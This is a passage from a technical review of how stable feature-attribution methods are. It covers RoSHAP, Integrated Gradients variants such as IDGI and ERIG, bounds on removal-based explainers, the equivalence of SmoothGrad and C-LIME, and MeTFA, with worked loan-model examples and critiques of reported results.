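4. For each feature $j$, add up the absolute scores over those rows to get a total, $U_j$.
5. Repeat, and estimate the distribution of $U_j$ across the runs.

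Tree-based models often ignore a feature entirely, and its total is then exactly zero. Let $P_{0j}$ be the share of runs with a zero total, $m_j$ the median of the other totals, and $s_j$ the standard deviation of all of them. The ranking score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

which is the product of activity ($1-P_{0j}$), strength ($m_j$) and stability ($m_j/s_j$). Suppose a feature's total is 10 in 80% of runs and zero in the rest. Its standard deviation is 4, so it scores $0.8 \times 100/4 = 20$. The zeros count against it twice, since they also widen the spread.

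A thousand runs require a thousand trained models. To reduce that number, Xiang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions $(U_j-\mu_j)/s_j$ approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of rows grows, where $\mu_j$ is the mean of $U_j$. A mean and a standard deviation then describe the whole distribution, and estimating them takes far fewer runs. Going from 1,000 runs to 10 cuts the SHAP computation about a hundredfold.

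The theorem assumes that no small group of rows dominates the total. This fails on the leukaemia data, so the distribution there was estimated directly from 500 runs. The theorem also assumes that the scores of different rows are independent, which is doubtful because all rows in a run share one model. If that model's trees leave out a feature, every row scores zero. In the simulation described next, one informative feature had a zero total in 37% of runs. If rows were independent, that would require only about one row per run, on average, to have a non-zero score. The simulation results support the normal approximation better than the theorem does, since the distributions were roughly bell-shaped apart from the zeros.

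### RoSHAP in simulations and on real data

The simulation had 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which carried information about the class. Xiang and colleagues fitted XGBoost, a tree-based model, and compared several rankings. "Gain" is XGBoost's own measure of importance.

| Ranking | Informative features in the top 12 | Rank of the strongest | Rank of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | 8 | 1 | 85 |
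| RoSHAP, 10 runs | 8 | 2 | 317 |
| SHAP, one run | 5 | 669 | 670 |
| LIME | 6 | 2 | 999 |
| XGBoost gain | 3 | 5 | 707 |

Ten runs were enough to find the strong features but not to rank the weak ones. The SHAP and gain rows probably come from different fits, because SHAP gave the strongest feature a score of zero while gain ranked it fifth, which is possible only if the trees used it. The comparison therefore shows how badly a single run can go but gives little evidence about a typical one. Xiang and colleagues also don't compare RoSHAP with a plain average of SHAP scores over the same refits, so the improvement may come mostly from repetition rather than the ranking formula.

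The RoSHAP paper also retrained models on real data using only the top-ranked features. With 1 to 15 genes, RoSHAP's selections gave strong accuracy on the leukaemia data. On 6,598 molecular shapes with 166 features, the rankings performed about equally well, and in predicting indoor location from 520 wireless access points, RoSHAP was competitive. These results are plotted but not tabulated. Accuracy is a weak test here because the three original leukaemia models all had perfect accuracy but produced different gene rankings.

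The last experiment retrained an image classifier 50 times. For a photograph of a ship, the highest-scoring patch was on the water in one run and on the ship in another, while the ship scored higher in the combined map. Combining runs may accurately describe what the training procedure usually learns, but a lender deploys one model. If that model doesn't use debt but most of its refits do, debt can rank highly in the combined explanation of a decision it didn't affect.

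RoSHAP also lacks SHAP's local accuracy, because its scores have no sign and don't add up to a prediction. A plain average of signed SHAP scores would still add up to the average prediction minus the average starting value. Xiang and colleagues fixed the random seed and left model-level randomness to future work, so RoSHAP doesn't yet cover the differences caused only by the seed that *The Attribution Impossibility* describes.

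### Where the noise in Integrated Gradients comes from

In practice, software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a series of small steps from the baseline to the input. If the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$ at step $k$, one can write the score of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i \approx \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i^{(k)} = 1,$$

where $w_i^{(k)}$ is the feature's share of that step. For Integrated Gradients, the share is proportional to $g_i\,\Delta x_i$, the slope times the distance the feature moves.

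Ordinary training doesn't keep these slopes smooth, and in a deep network they fluctuate sharply between nearby points. At a step where the output rises by 0.1, one pixel might receive an attribution of +5.0 and its neighbour −4.9. A faint change to the image can greatly alter both attributions without changing their sum.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the path, moving only the pixels with small partial derivatives at each step. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) keep the original path but change how each step's attribution is divided among the pixels. They split the step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Since the output doesn't change in the perpendicular direction, they treat any attribution from it as noise and remove it. Each pixel's share is then proportional to $g_i^2$, the square of its partial derivative.

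Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, object that noisy slopes still feed directly into these shares. They choose the shares with the highest entropy, meaning the most even ones, that keep the average squared slope $\sum_i w_i g_i^2$ above a threshold. The solution is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the steepest features, and a high one divides it almost equally. For a small input change $\eta$, Myana and colleagues bound the part of the attribution's change that comes from shifting shares by approximately

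$$\frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,|\Gamma|\,\|\eta\|}{2\tau},$$

where $L_f$ limits the slope of the model, $L_g$ limits how fast the slope changes, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. These limits are generally intractable for deep networks, so the bound can't determine $\tau$. Myana and colleagues tuned it on image classifiers and settled on 3.

### What the entropy term gives up

The bound keeps improving as $\tau$ rises, but the attributions also get closer to an equal split. The earlier loan model illustrates this, with its three inputs now allowed to vary continuously from 0 to 1. Every row sums to −0.350.

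| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | +0.050 | −0.150 | −0.250 |
| IDGI | −0.010 | −0.091 | −0.249 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 0.01$ | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.342 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | −0.116 | −0.116 | −0.118 |

The applicant's income raised the score, but squaring the slopes discards their signs, so IDGI and ERIG count it against the applicant. At $\tau = 3$, ERIG barely distinguishes the features because the squared slopes never exceed 0.09. Nobody tuned that temperature for loan tables, but the example shows that $\tau$ is meaningful only relative to the model's units. Expressing the loan score in percentage points would multiply the squared slopes by 10,000 and change how ERIG divides the credit. The same change would only multiply the Integrated Gradients and IDGI attributions by 100.

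ERIG keeps completeness, meaning that its scores sum to the change in output. It also gives identical attributions to networks that compute the same function, and equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Like IDGI, it loses linearity. Unlike IDGI, it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores, because the feature's slope is zero but $\exp(0) = 1$, so the feature still receives a share. If the loan table had a fourth column that the model never used, ERIG at $\tau = 3$ would give it about −0.087. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, the zero score for ignored features and invariance to implementation together, so any other method fails at least one of them in some cases.

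### ERIG's reported gains

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on eleven image classifiers, six with ImageNet photographs and five with pet photographs. The results for ResNet101 on ImageNet are typical.

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.395 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.327 |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.162 |
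| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.687 | 0.0100 | 0.000086 |
| Relative instability (lower is better) | 30.3 | 18.7 | 1.07 |
| Milliseconds per step | 1.59 | 1.89 | 1.98 |

The insertion and deletion metrics add or remove pixels in order of attribution and track the model's confidence. ERIG and IDGI score almost the same on both. ERIG's attributions overlap more with the object, but its main advantage is stability, which Myana and colleagues report as 47 times better on average than that of the next-best method.

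Much of that figure reflects scale, because max-sensitivity measures the absolute change in an attribution, so smaller scores look more stable. Relative instability divides that change by the size of the attribution, and on this measure ERIG's advantage over Integrated Gradients falls from about 8,000-fold to 28-fold. The two ratios imply that ERIG's maps are about 280 times smaller. Part of this reduction is legitimate, since large positive and negative scores no longer cancel each other.

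But ERIG's maps also appear to be nearly flat. If the output rises by 0.5 between a black image and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, completeness makes the average pixel score about $10^{-5}$. ERIG's reported noise level for ResNet101 corresponds to a pixel-to-pixel variation of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, less than a thousandth of that average. Insertion and deletion can't detect this because they use only the order of the pixels. A nearly flat map also does well on relative instability, because the constant part makes up most of its magnitude. However, Myana and colleagues report that ERIG's shares become as concentrated as IDGI's where the output climbs quickly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Subtracting each map's average before measuring stability would help settle the matter.

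The results on the relative measure also have an exception. For one vision transformer on the pet photographs, ERIG did worst of the six methods tested, scoring 26.0 against 10.2 for Integrated Gradients. ERIG still depends on the baseline. For another transformer, EVA-02, replacing the black baseline with Gaussian noise cut the overlap with the object by three quarters. Restoring the sign of the slopes raised the overlap for ResNet101 to 0.251, but insertion fell to 0.311 and max-sensitivity rose almost fiftyfold.

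### Do separate repairs duplicate effort?

RoSHAP and ERIG address mostly different problems. ERIG explains one trained network and can't show how the ranking would change after retraining. RoSHAP measures the variation between models, but if each model's gradient map is noisy, it has to average out that noise by refitting the model repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute. ERIG's formula also doesn't work for decision trees, because their output is flat between jumps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

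The evidence of duplication is much stronger among the many repairs for Integrated Gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reduces noise with yet another path, which introduces an image's dominant structures first. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages the attribution over baselines along the original line, then proves that this equals a weighted integral of a kind that Kamalov and Thabtah had already published with a co-author in 2025. With uniform sampling, the variance of the noise falls to a third. For a linear model, however, the formula also halves every score, so the standard deviation of the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score.

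*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examined methods that use image generators to produce curved paths. These methods had changed both the baseline and the path, so it was unclear which change helped. When Kavak and Wachinger straightened the paths but kept the endpoints, attribution quality stayed the same or improved. Averaging ordinary Integrated Gradients over random-noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics and needed no generator. Researchers working on elaborate paths had often overlooked this simpler solution, even though averaging over baselines was already an established idea.

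Each variant also needs its own verification. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) tried to reproduce the IDGI results but found the released code insufficient, so they had to write much of the evaluation themselves. They ran six methods on ten models with about 35,000 images each. The gains were mostly reproduced, but IDGI was more sensitive to the number of steps than the methods it modifies.

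A defender of method-specific work can reply that Kavak and Wachinger found the simpler solution by examining the components of Integrated Gradients, which a fix that treats explainers as interchangeable would never require. The waste came from missing controls, and a broader method can omit them just as easily. RoSHAP, for example, was not compared with a plain average. Sarpong and Commey offer a partial remedy by describing attribution methods in terms of five choices, including the reference and the path. Old ideas are easier to recognize when researchers state which of these choices a new variant changes.

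### Which parts can move to another explainer

Xiang and colleagues write that their framework "applies to any additive attribution method". Its construction supports this claim, because the ranking formula uses only totals of absolute scores, which could also come from LIME or Integrated Gradients. Despite its name, RoSHAP is therefore built like a general-purpose fix. It is more similar to MeTFA, another such fix that works from repeated explanations, than to S-LIME, whose repeated sampling depends on LIME's regression.

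The ranking formula is still tied to SHAP. Xiang and colleagues tested it only on SHAP scores, and its activity term, $1-P_{0j}$, is most useful when an explainer returns exact zeros, as SHAP does for trees. Integrated Gradients rarely gives a feature exactly zero in every row, so this term would be close to 1 for nearly all features and would no longer help rank them.

ERIG applies to fewer attribution methods. Its shares, like IDGI's, work on any path from a baseline to an input, including the one that Guided Integrated Gradients chooses, but LIME and Kernel SHAP have neither a path nor gradients. General-purpose smoothing can also be added to ERIG, but with total computation held at 200 passes, this increased relative instability on four of the six ImageNet models.

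RoSHAP works with more explainers than S-LIME because it needs only their finished scores, but fewer people may be able to use it. It also requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model at least several times. An auditor who can only query a lender's model could run S-LIME, but not RoSHAP or ERIG.

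## What LIME, SHAP and similar methods share, and how far one fix can carry

A fix or a theorem can apply to a family of explainers with a common structure, which is broader than repairing one explainer and narrower than fixing all of them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analyse one such family, whose methods withhold some features from the model and record how the output changes. The family includes LIME, SHAP, occlusion, which withholds one feature at a time, and RISE, which hides random parts of an image and scores each part by the model's average output when that part is visible.

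### Removing features and summarising the effect

Most models need a complete input, so an explainer that withholds a feature has to put something in its place. Let $x_S$ be the features it keeps and $x_{\bar S}$ the rest. It fills the gaps with values drawn from a distribution $q$ and averages the outputs:

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big].$$

Lin and colleagues compare three choices of $q$:

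- Baseline removal always inserts the same fixed value, such as a typical income.
- Marginal removal draws values from the whole data set and ignores the features that stay.
- Conditional removal draws only values that fit the features that stay, so a 22-year-old never receives thirty years of employment.

Baseline and marginal removal are easy to compute. Conditional removal usually requires a second model to predict the missing values, and that model's errors affect the explanation.

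The explainer must also turn the outputs into scores. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible sets $S$. If $v$ lists the output for each of them, every explainer in the family computes

$$\phi = Av,$$

where $A$ is a fixed table of weights. Occlusion subtracts the output without a feature from the full output. SHAP uses the Shapley weights. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features and counts each set equally. RISE averages outputs and subtracts nothing.

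LIME's weights come from its regression, so they depend on the kernel. Without the penalty, a very wide kernel turns LIME into the Banzhaf value, and calculations by Lin and colleagues indicate that a very narrow one turns it into occlusion. Consistent with this, the two LIME scores given earlier for debt in the loan model, −0.162 and −0.188, lie between its Banzhaf value of −0.150 and its occlusion score of −0.200. For 10 to 25 features, LIME at its default kernel widths nearly matched the Banzhaf value.

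### How far the scores can move

The bounds need two facts about the model. Its output must change by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, which makes $L$ the model's steepest slope, and its outputs must never exceed some size $B$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, Lin and colleagues then prove that

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\| \le g \cdot h \cdot \|x-x'\|.$$

The factor $g$ equals $L$ for baseline and marginal removal, and $L + 2BM$ for conditional removal. The factor $h$ equals $2\sqrt d$ for SHAP, the Banzhaf value and occlusion, and $\sqrt d$ for RISE.

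Baseline removal gives both inputs the same filler values, so each of the $2^d$ outputs changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. The positive weights in a SHAP score sum to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so the score changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$. Combining $d$ such scores into one distance multiplies this limit by $\sqrt d$. RISE has no negative weights, which halves its limit.

$L$ and $B$ depend on the model, and $h$ depends on the summary. $M$ applies only to conditional removal and measures how fast the filler values change when the kept features change. If debt and missed payments are strongly correlated, a slightly different payment record changes which debts are plausible. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives $M \approx 1.5$. With $B = 1$, this adds about 3 to $L$.

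Suppose the loan model's inputs vary continuously from 0 (typical) to 1 (this applicant), with a baseline of 0. The model is steepest at the applicant's values, where its slopes are 0.05, −0.20 and −0.30, so $L = \sqrt{0.05^2+0.20^2+0.30^2} \approx 0.364$. If debt falls from 1 to 0.9, the bound for SHAP is $0.364 \times 2\sqrt3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.126$.

| Explainer | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Actual change | Limit |
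|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.050 | −0.200 | −0.300 | 0.022 | 0.126 |
| SHAP | +0.050 | −0.150 | −0.250 | 0.016 | 0.126 |
| RISE | +0.475 | +0.375 | +0.325 | 0.020 | 0.063 |

The SHAP scores change by an eighth of what their bound allows. RISE's bound is half of SHAP's, but its scores change more, so a lower bound doesn't identify the more stable explainer.

The factor $h$ can also be improved for the Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues measure each table of weights in a second way, by its spectral norm, which limits the change in the scores relative to the combined change in all $2^d$ outputs. For the Banzhaf value this norm is $2^{1-d/2}$, the lowest in a broad class of summaries. If no output changes by more than $\epsilon$, their combined change is at most $2^{d/2}\epsilon$, and multiplying the two gives a limit of $2\epsilon$, however many features there are. For 20 superpixels,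 the general formula gives $8.9\epsilon$. However, the Banzhaf value does not satisfy local accuracy. Among the summaries that do, SHAP has the lowest spectral norm.

A second theorem covers changes to the model. For two models $f$ and $f'$,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\| \le h \cdot \|f-f'\|_\infty,$$

where $\|f-f'\|_\infty$ is the largest gap between their outputs. With baseline or marginal removal, this gap covers every possible input. With conditional removal, it covers only realistic ones. If two loan models never differ by more than 0.001, their SHAP scores differ by at most $2\sqrt3 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0035$.

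Suppose instead that two models agree to within 0.01 only on realistic applicants, and that 30% of the filled-in inputs are unrealistic. With $B=1$, the limit on the difference in a single averaged output rises to $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.607$, which is too large to guarantee much. The attack by Slack and colleagues exploits this possible disagreement on unrealistic inputs. Conditional removal solves the problem in principle, but it weakens the guarantee for input changes by adding $2BM$.

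### What the experiments confirm

Lin and colleagues checked the bounds on a logistic regression with four features, for which they could calculate $L$. They explained 50 test points and altered each one 50 times at each distance. The largest changes in the SHAP scores stayed below the bounds for baseline and marginal removal, and grew in proportion when the researchers scaled up the model's coefficients. The bounds were loose, though. With two identical features, the formula for conditional removal gives an infinite bound, but the observed changes were finite, though larger than with the other two removal methods.

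For the second theorem, they built two models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) and made the first two features identical, so the models agree on every realistic input. SHAP with conditional removal gave the two models almost the same scores, whereas baseline and marginal removal could give very different ones. However, conditional removal splits the credit between the two identical features, even though one has a coefficient of zero. A lender debugging the model would wrongly conclude that it uses both.

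Training with weight decay, which tends to lower $L$, made attributions steadier on four data sets. On two of them, Lin and colleagues also compared explanations by correlation, which ignores overall scale, and saw the same trend, so smaller scores alone don't explain the gain.

They also tested whether the explanations depend on the model by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer. On a wine-quality network, the correlation between the old and new removal-based scores fell to almost zero. For Integrated Gradients it stayed around 0.5, probably because that method multiplies slopes by the input's distance from the baseline, which randomising the network doesn't change. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing this check, so the result seems to depend on the network and the measure.

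The main theorems assume that the explainer evaluates every set of features exactly. In practice it samples, and Lin and colleagues show that sampling the filler values adds a separate term to the bound. To estimate one averaged output to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$m \ge \frac{2B^2\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

fillers. For $B=1$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$ this is about 2,950. The extra term doesn't vanish as $x'$ approaches $x$, because two runs on the same input still draw different fillers. LIME's random choice of masks, which S-LIME and GLIME address, is a further source of noise that none of these bounds cover.

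### Where SmoothGrad and LIME agree

Some results connect removal-based explainers to gradient methods. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and averages the model's gradients at the noisy copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare it with C-LIME, a simplified LIME that draws the same noisy copies and fits a linear model to the outputs. With enough samples, both return

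$$\phi = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. If the noise is independent across features with variance $\sigma^2$, feature $i$ scores $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$. This is the ordinary least-squares slope, so it is what C-LIME computes. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, shows that it also equals the average gradient.

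The flat-region function from earlier illustrates the result at $x=2$, where the plain gradient is zero. With $\sigma=1$, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1 (assuming it stays 1 for negative inputs), so SmoothGrad's average slope is about 0.16. C-LIME doesn't use gradients, but the line it fits also has a slope of about 0.16.

Because the two methods agree, a robustness proof for one also applies to the other. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both change smoothly with the input, but their limit on the rate of change, $G/(2\sigma)$, is too small. Here $G$ is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. For $f(x)=|x|$, the largest gradient is 1, but the averaged gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ near zero. Replacing the factor of one half with $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ corrects the limit. Doubling the width of the noise still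 halves it.

The proof does not extend to LIME as people use it, because C-LIME has no masks, kernel weights, penalty or feature selection. C-LIME also leaves out a step in LIME's default software that sorts numerical features into bins. With bins, a tiny rise in income that crosses a bin edge changes the feature LIME is scoring, so no smoothness result can rule out a jump in the attribution. Agarwal and colleagues left SHAP and Integrated Gradients to future work.

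C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree given enough samples, but they are not equally stable when samples are limited. On data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, their explanations nearly matched after as few as 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires, but SmoothGrad settled faster and varied less between neighbouring inputs. C-LIME's sample-size bound also contains a factor of $d$ that SmoothGrad's lacks. Fixing C-LIME's sampling would therefore address a problem that SmoothGrad has to a lesser degree.

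*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the comparison to eight explainers, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It describes each as the best linear approximation of the model in some neighbourhood, under some measure of error. SmoothGrad matches the model's gradients at inputs with Gaussian noise added, Integrated Gradients matches them along the line from the baseline to the input, and LIME matches the model's outputs over masked inputs. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, two popular methods for neural networks, don't fit this description.

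Han and colleagues prove a limit on explanations of this common form. If one is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least the distance between the model and the nearest linear model. For the loan model that distance is 0.025, because no linear formula can reproduce the joint effect of debt and missed payments. So a general-purpose fix cannot make one linear explanation accurate everywhere. If the fix averages over nearby inputs, it also changes the neighbourhood the explanation describes.

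### The argument from generality

The argument for general-purpose fixes is that explainers share causes of instability, so researchers should build fixes that target a shared cause and help all of them. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) reason along these lines in *Is your explanation stable?* for MeTFA, which they designed to work with any explainer. However, they attribute instability to different causes in two kinds of explainer: sampling in black-box explainers, and the sensitivity of gradients to small input changes in gradient-based ones.

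The premise of shared causes holds well within the removal-based family, where every score depends on $L$, but less well across families. If we add a ripple of $0.001\sin(1000a)$ to the loan score, where $a$ is income, neither the loan score nor income's SHAP score changes by more than 0.001. But the gradient for income now swings between −0.95 and +1.05 as $a$ changes by about 0.003. Removal-based explainers need a model whose output changes slowly, while plain gradients need one whose slope changes slowly. Gradient methods also differ from one another, since the ripple's slopes cancel along the path of Integrated Gradients and leave its scores almost unchanged.

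Sampling noise is a separate problem from sensitivity to input changes. When Lin and colleagues drew more filler values, the noise term in their experiment shrank but the sensitivity stayed the same. A smoother model would reduce the sensitivity but not the noise. Unrealistic samples are another cause of trouble for LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE and occlusion, but not for plain gradients, which query the model only at the input. Sarpong and Commey prescribe realistic perturbations for that problem and path integration for gradients that vanish in flat regions.

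A defender of general-purpose fixes can answer that a fix doesn't need a single cause to work on. Averaging reduces variation wherever it comes from. This is a good reply, but averaging does something different in each case:

- For sampling noise, averaging repeated runs on the same input works and leaves the meaning of the scores alone. A hundred independent runs cut the noise to a tenth.
- For sharp gradients, repeated runs on the same input are identical, so averaging helps only if one also adds noise to the input. The result then describes a neighbourhood instead of a point. Sarpong and Commey see the real tension here, between faithfulness at the input and faithfulness averaged over its surroundings.
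- For unrealistic samples, averaging may not help at all, since every run can contain the same distortion.

Averaging can fail even for LIME, whose instability looks like pure sampling noise. In the narrow-kernel setting that GLIME repairs, the regularization penalty shrinks a single coefficient to a third of its proper size when a run uses 1,000 masks. Averaging ten such runs makes the coefficient steadier but leaves it at a third of the proper size. A single run with all 10,000 masks uses the same number of queries but gives the data ten times the weight against the same penalty, so the coefficient reaches five sixths of its proper size. A user who treats the explainer as a black box would have no reason to prefer the single run.

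A fix for a shared cause may not help every explainer equally or without drawbacks. Any removal-based explainer can adopt conditional removal, which tightens the guarantee against model changes for all of them. But it also loosens the guarantee against input changes and can lead an explainer to credit features the model ignores. How much each explainer gains from a fix has to be measured, and MeTFA helps some more than others.

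A shared cause does not always justify building a general-purpose fix, because the cause may lie outside the explainer. Lin and colleagues prove that $h$ equals $2\sqrt d$ for every linear summary that keeps a feature's score between its smallest and largest effects on the output. They infer that robust attributions depend largely on a robust model. The fix that would help the most methods in this family is then a smoother model, which an outside auditor cannot train. But an auditor with a sample of realistic data can change the removal rule, and one implementation of conditional removal would work for SHAP, RISE and occlusion.

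## Averaging explanations from any method: MeTFA and optimised aggregation

Conditional removal can help only explainers that withhold features, but averaging applies more widely because it needs only an explainer's finished scores. MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution) runs one explainer on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. Optimised aggregation combines the scores that several explainers give the same input. Both extend an idea first used to improve gradient explanations.

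### From SmoothGrad to a general recipe

Because the gradients of a deep network fluctuate sharply between nearby images, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), averaged them over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_t),\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They set the standard deviation of the noise to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye and conceded that the network might really rely on the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map.

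That concession matters because averaging a model's gradients over noisy inputs gives the gradient of the averaged model. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a blurred model, $\tilde f(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)]$, and its scores describe the original model only to the extent that the two behave alike. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. They also prove that composing a fragile model with a kernel, a form of smoothing, makes its explanations strictly more robust. This gain in robustness comes with a loss of faithfulness. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure a similar loss, which they call the "explanation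 gap", for methods that smooth by explaining a surrogate model.

The added noise can also push inputs outside their valid range. If 0 is black and 1 is white, half the noisy copies of a black pixel have values below 0. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps to such out-of-range samples, puts the proportion as high as 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

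*NoiseGrad* (2021) adds the noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and a combined version, FusionGrad, perturbs both. An outside auditor can't alter the weights, but anyone who can run an explainer can run it on noisy inputs. Smilkov and colleagues had already tried that with Integrated Gradients and with Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Yeh and colleagues then extended the approach to any explainer.

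### When smoothing preserves faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the original explanation's max-sensitivities at nearby points. Suppose the original max-sensitivity is 1.0 at points carrying a tenth of the weight and 0.1 at the rest. After smoothing, the explanation can change by at most $0.1\times1.0+0.9\times0.1=0.19$. This is a large improvement at a point where the original max-sensitivity was 1.0, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement where it was already 0.1.

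For infidelity they prove that

$$\text{smoothed infidelity at } x \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\times\text{average infidelity nearby}.$$

$C_1$ is small when the model responds to perturbations in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood while the explanations vary a lot. $C_2$ is small when the errors of nearby explanations have opposite signs and cancel. With $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.5$, the smoothed explanation has at most 63% of the average infidelity. If a wider neighbourhood raises $C_1$ to 0.09, the bound rises to 125% and no longer guarantees an improvement, which is why Yeh and colleagues recommend only modest smoothing. (The printed theorem allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only below 1/4.) *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that explanations should have, cites evidence that averaging over a region can drastically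 reduce faithfulness.

Their experiments show that the same fix can help some explainers more than others. On ImageNet, smoothing cut the max-sensitivity of Guided Backpropagation from 1.09 to 0.41 and of Integrated Gradients from 0.93 to 0.48, but barely changed their infidelity. On the small images of CIFAR-10, it left the plain gradient's max-sensitivity at 1.15 but lowered its infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94.

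Lower infidelity didn't always help people, either. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier that relied on a picture and another that relied on its caption, and asked 16 participants to tell from the explanations which was which. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, the same as guessing. With an explanation that directly minimised infidelity, their accuracy was 88%.

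### How MeTFA tests and smooths the scores

Gan and colleagues object to the mean because a single extreme score can distort it when there are few copies. MeTFA estimates the median instead. For an explainer whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the procedure has five steps:

1. Add random noise to the input $N$ times, weakly enough that the prediction should hold.
2. Run the explainer on each noisy copy, so that every feature has $N$ scores.
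3. Choose a threshold $h$ between high and low scores. By default, a clustering algorithm finds it by splitting all the scores into two groups.
4. Count how many of a feature's scores reach $h$, and test whether its median lies above or below $h$.
5. Sort the feature's scores and average the central ones.

The fourth step produces a map of important, unimportant and undecided features. The fifth produces a smoothed score for every feature.

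The test works like a series of coin tosses. If a feature's median is exactly $h$, each score has an even chance of exceeding $h$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The probability that at least $k$ of $N$ scores do so is

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,0.5^{N}.$$

With $N=10$, this probability is 11/1024, or 0.011, for nine or more scores and 56/1024, or 0.055, for eight or more. At $\alpha=0.05$, MeTFA therefore marks a feature important only if at least nine of its ten scores reach the threshold, and unimportant only if at most one does. This bound holds for any $N$, whereas one based on the central limit theorem needs many copies to be valid.

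For the smoothed score, $k_1$ is the largest $k$ for which the probability of $k$ or fewer heads in $N$ tosses is at most $\alpha/2=0.025$. The probability is 0.011 for one head or none and 0.055 for two or fewer, so $k_1=1$ and $k_2=N-k_1=9$. The confidence interval for the median runs from the smallest score to the ninth smallest. MeTFA averages the scores strictly between these two, from the second smallest to the eighth.

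Suppose debt gets the scores 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.95 over ten noisy copies of a loan application. The last score raises the mean to 0.30, but MeTFA's smoothed score is 0.23. If the threshold is 0.30, only one score reaches it, so MeTFA marks debt as unimportant.

The definition discards one low score and two high ones, so it biases the smoothed score slightly downward. If a feature's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected smoothed score is 5/11, or about 0.45, instead of 0.5. Averaging the second-lowest through ninth-lowest scores would remove this bias.

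Using a median also changes what the scores mean. Averaged SHAP scores keep their sum, but medians taken separately for each feature may not. A median also exaggerates small differences in the all-or-nothing maps that Gan and colleagues obtain from LIME. With many copies, a patch that LIME selects 45% of the time scores near 0 and one that it selects 55% of the time scores near 1, although their means would be 0.45 and 0.55.

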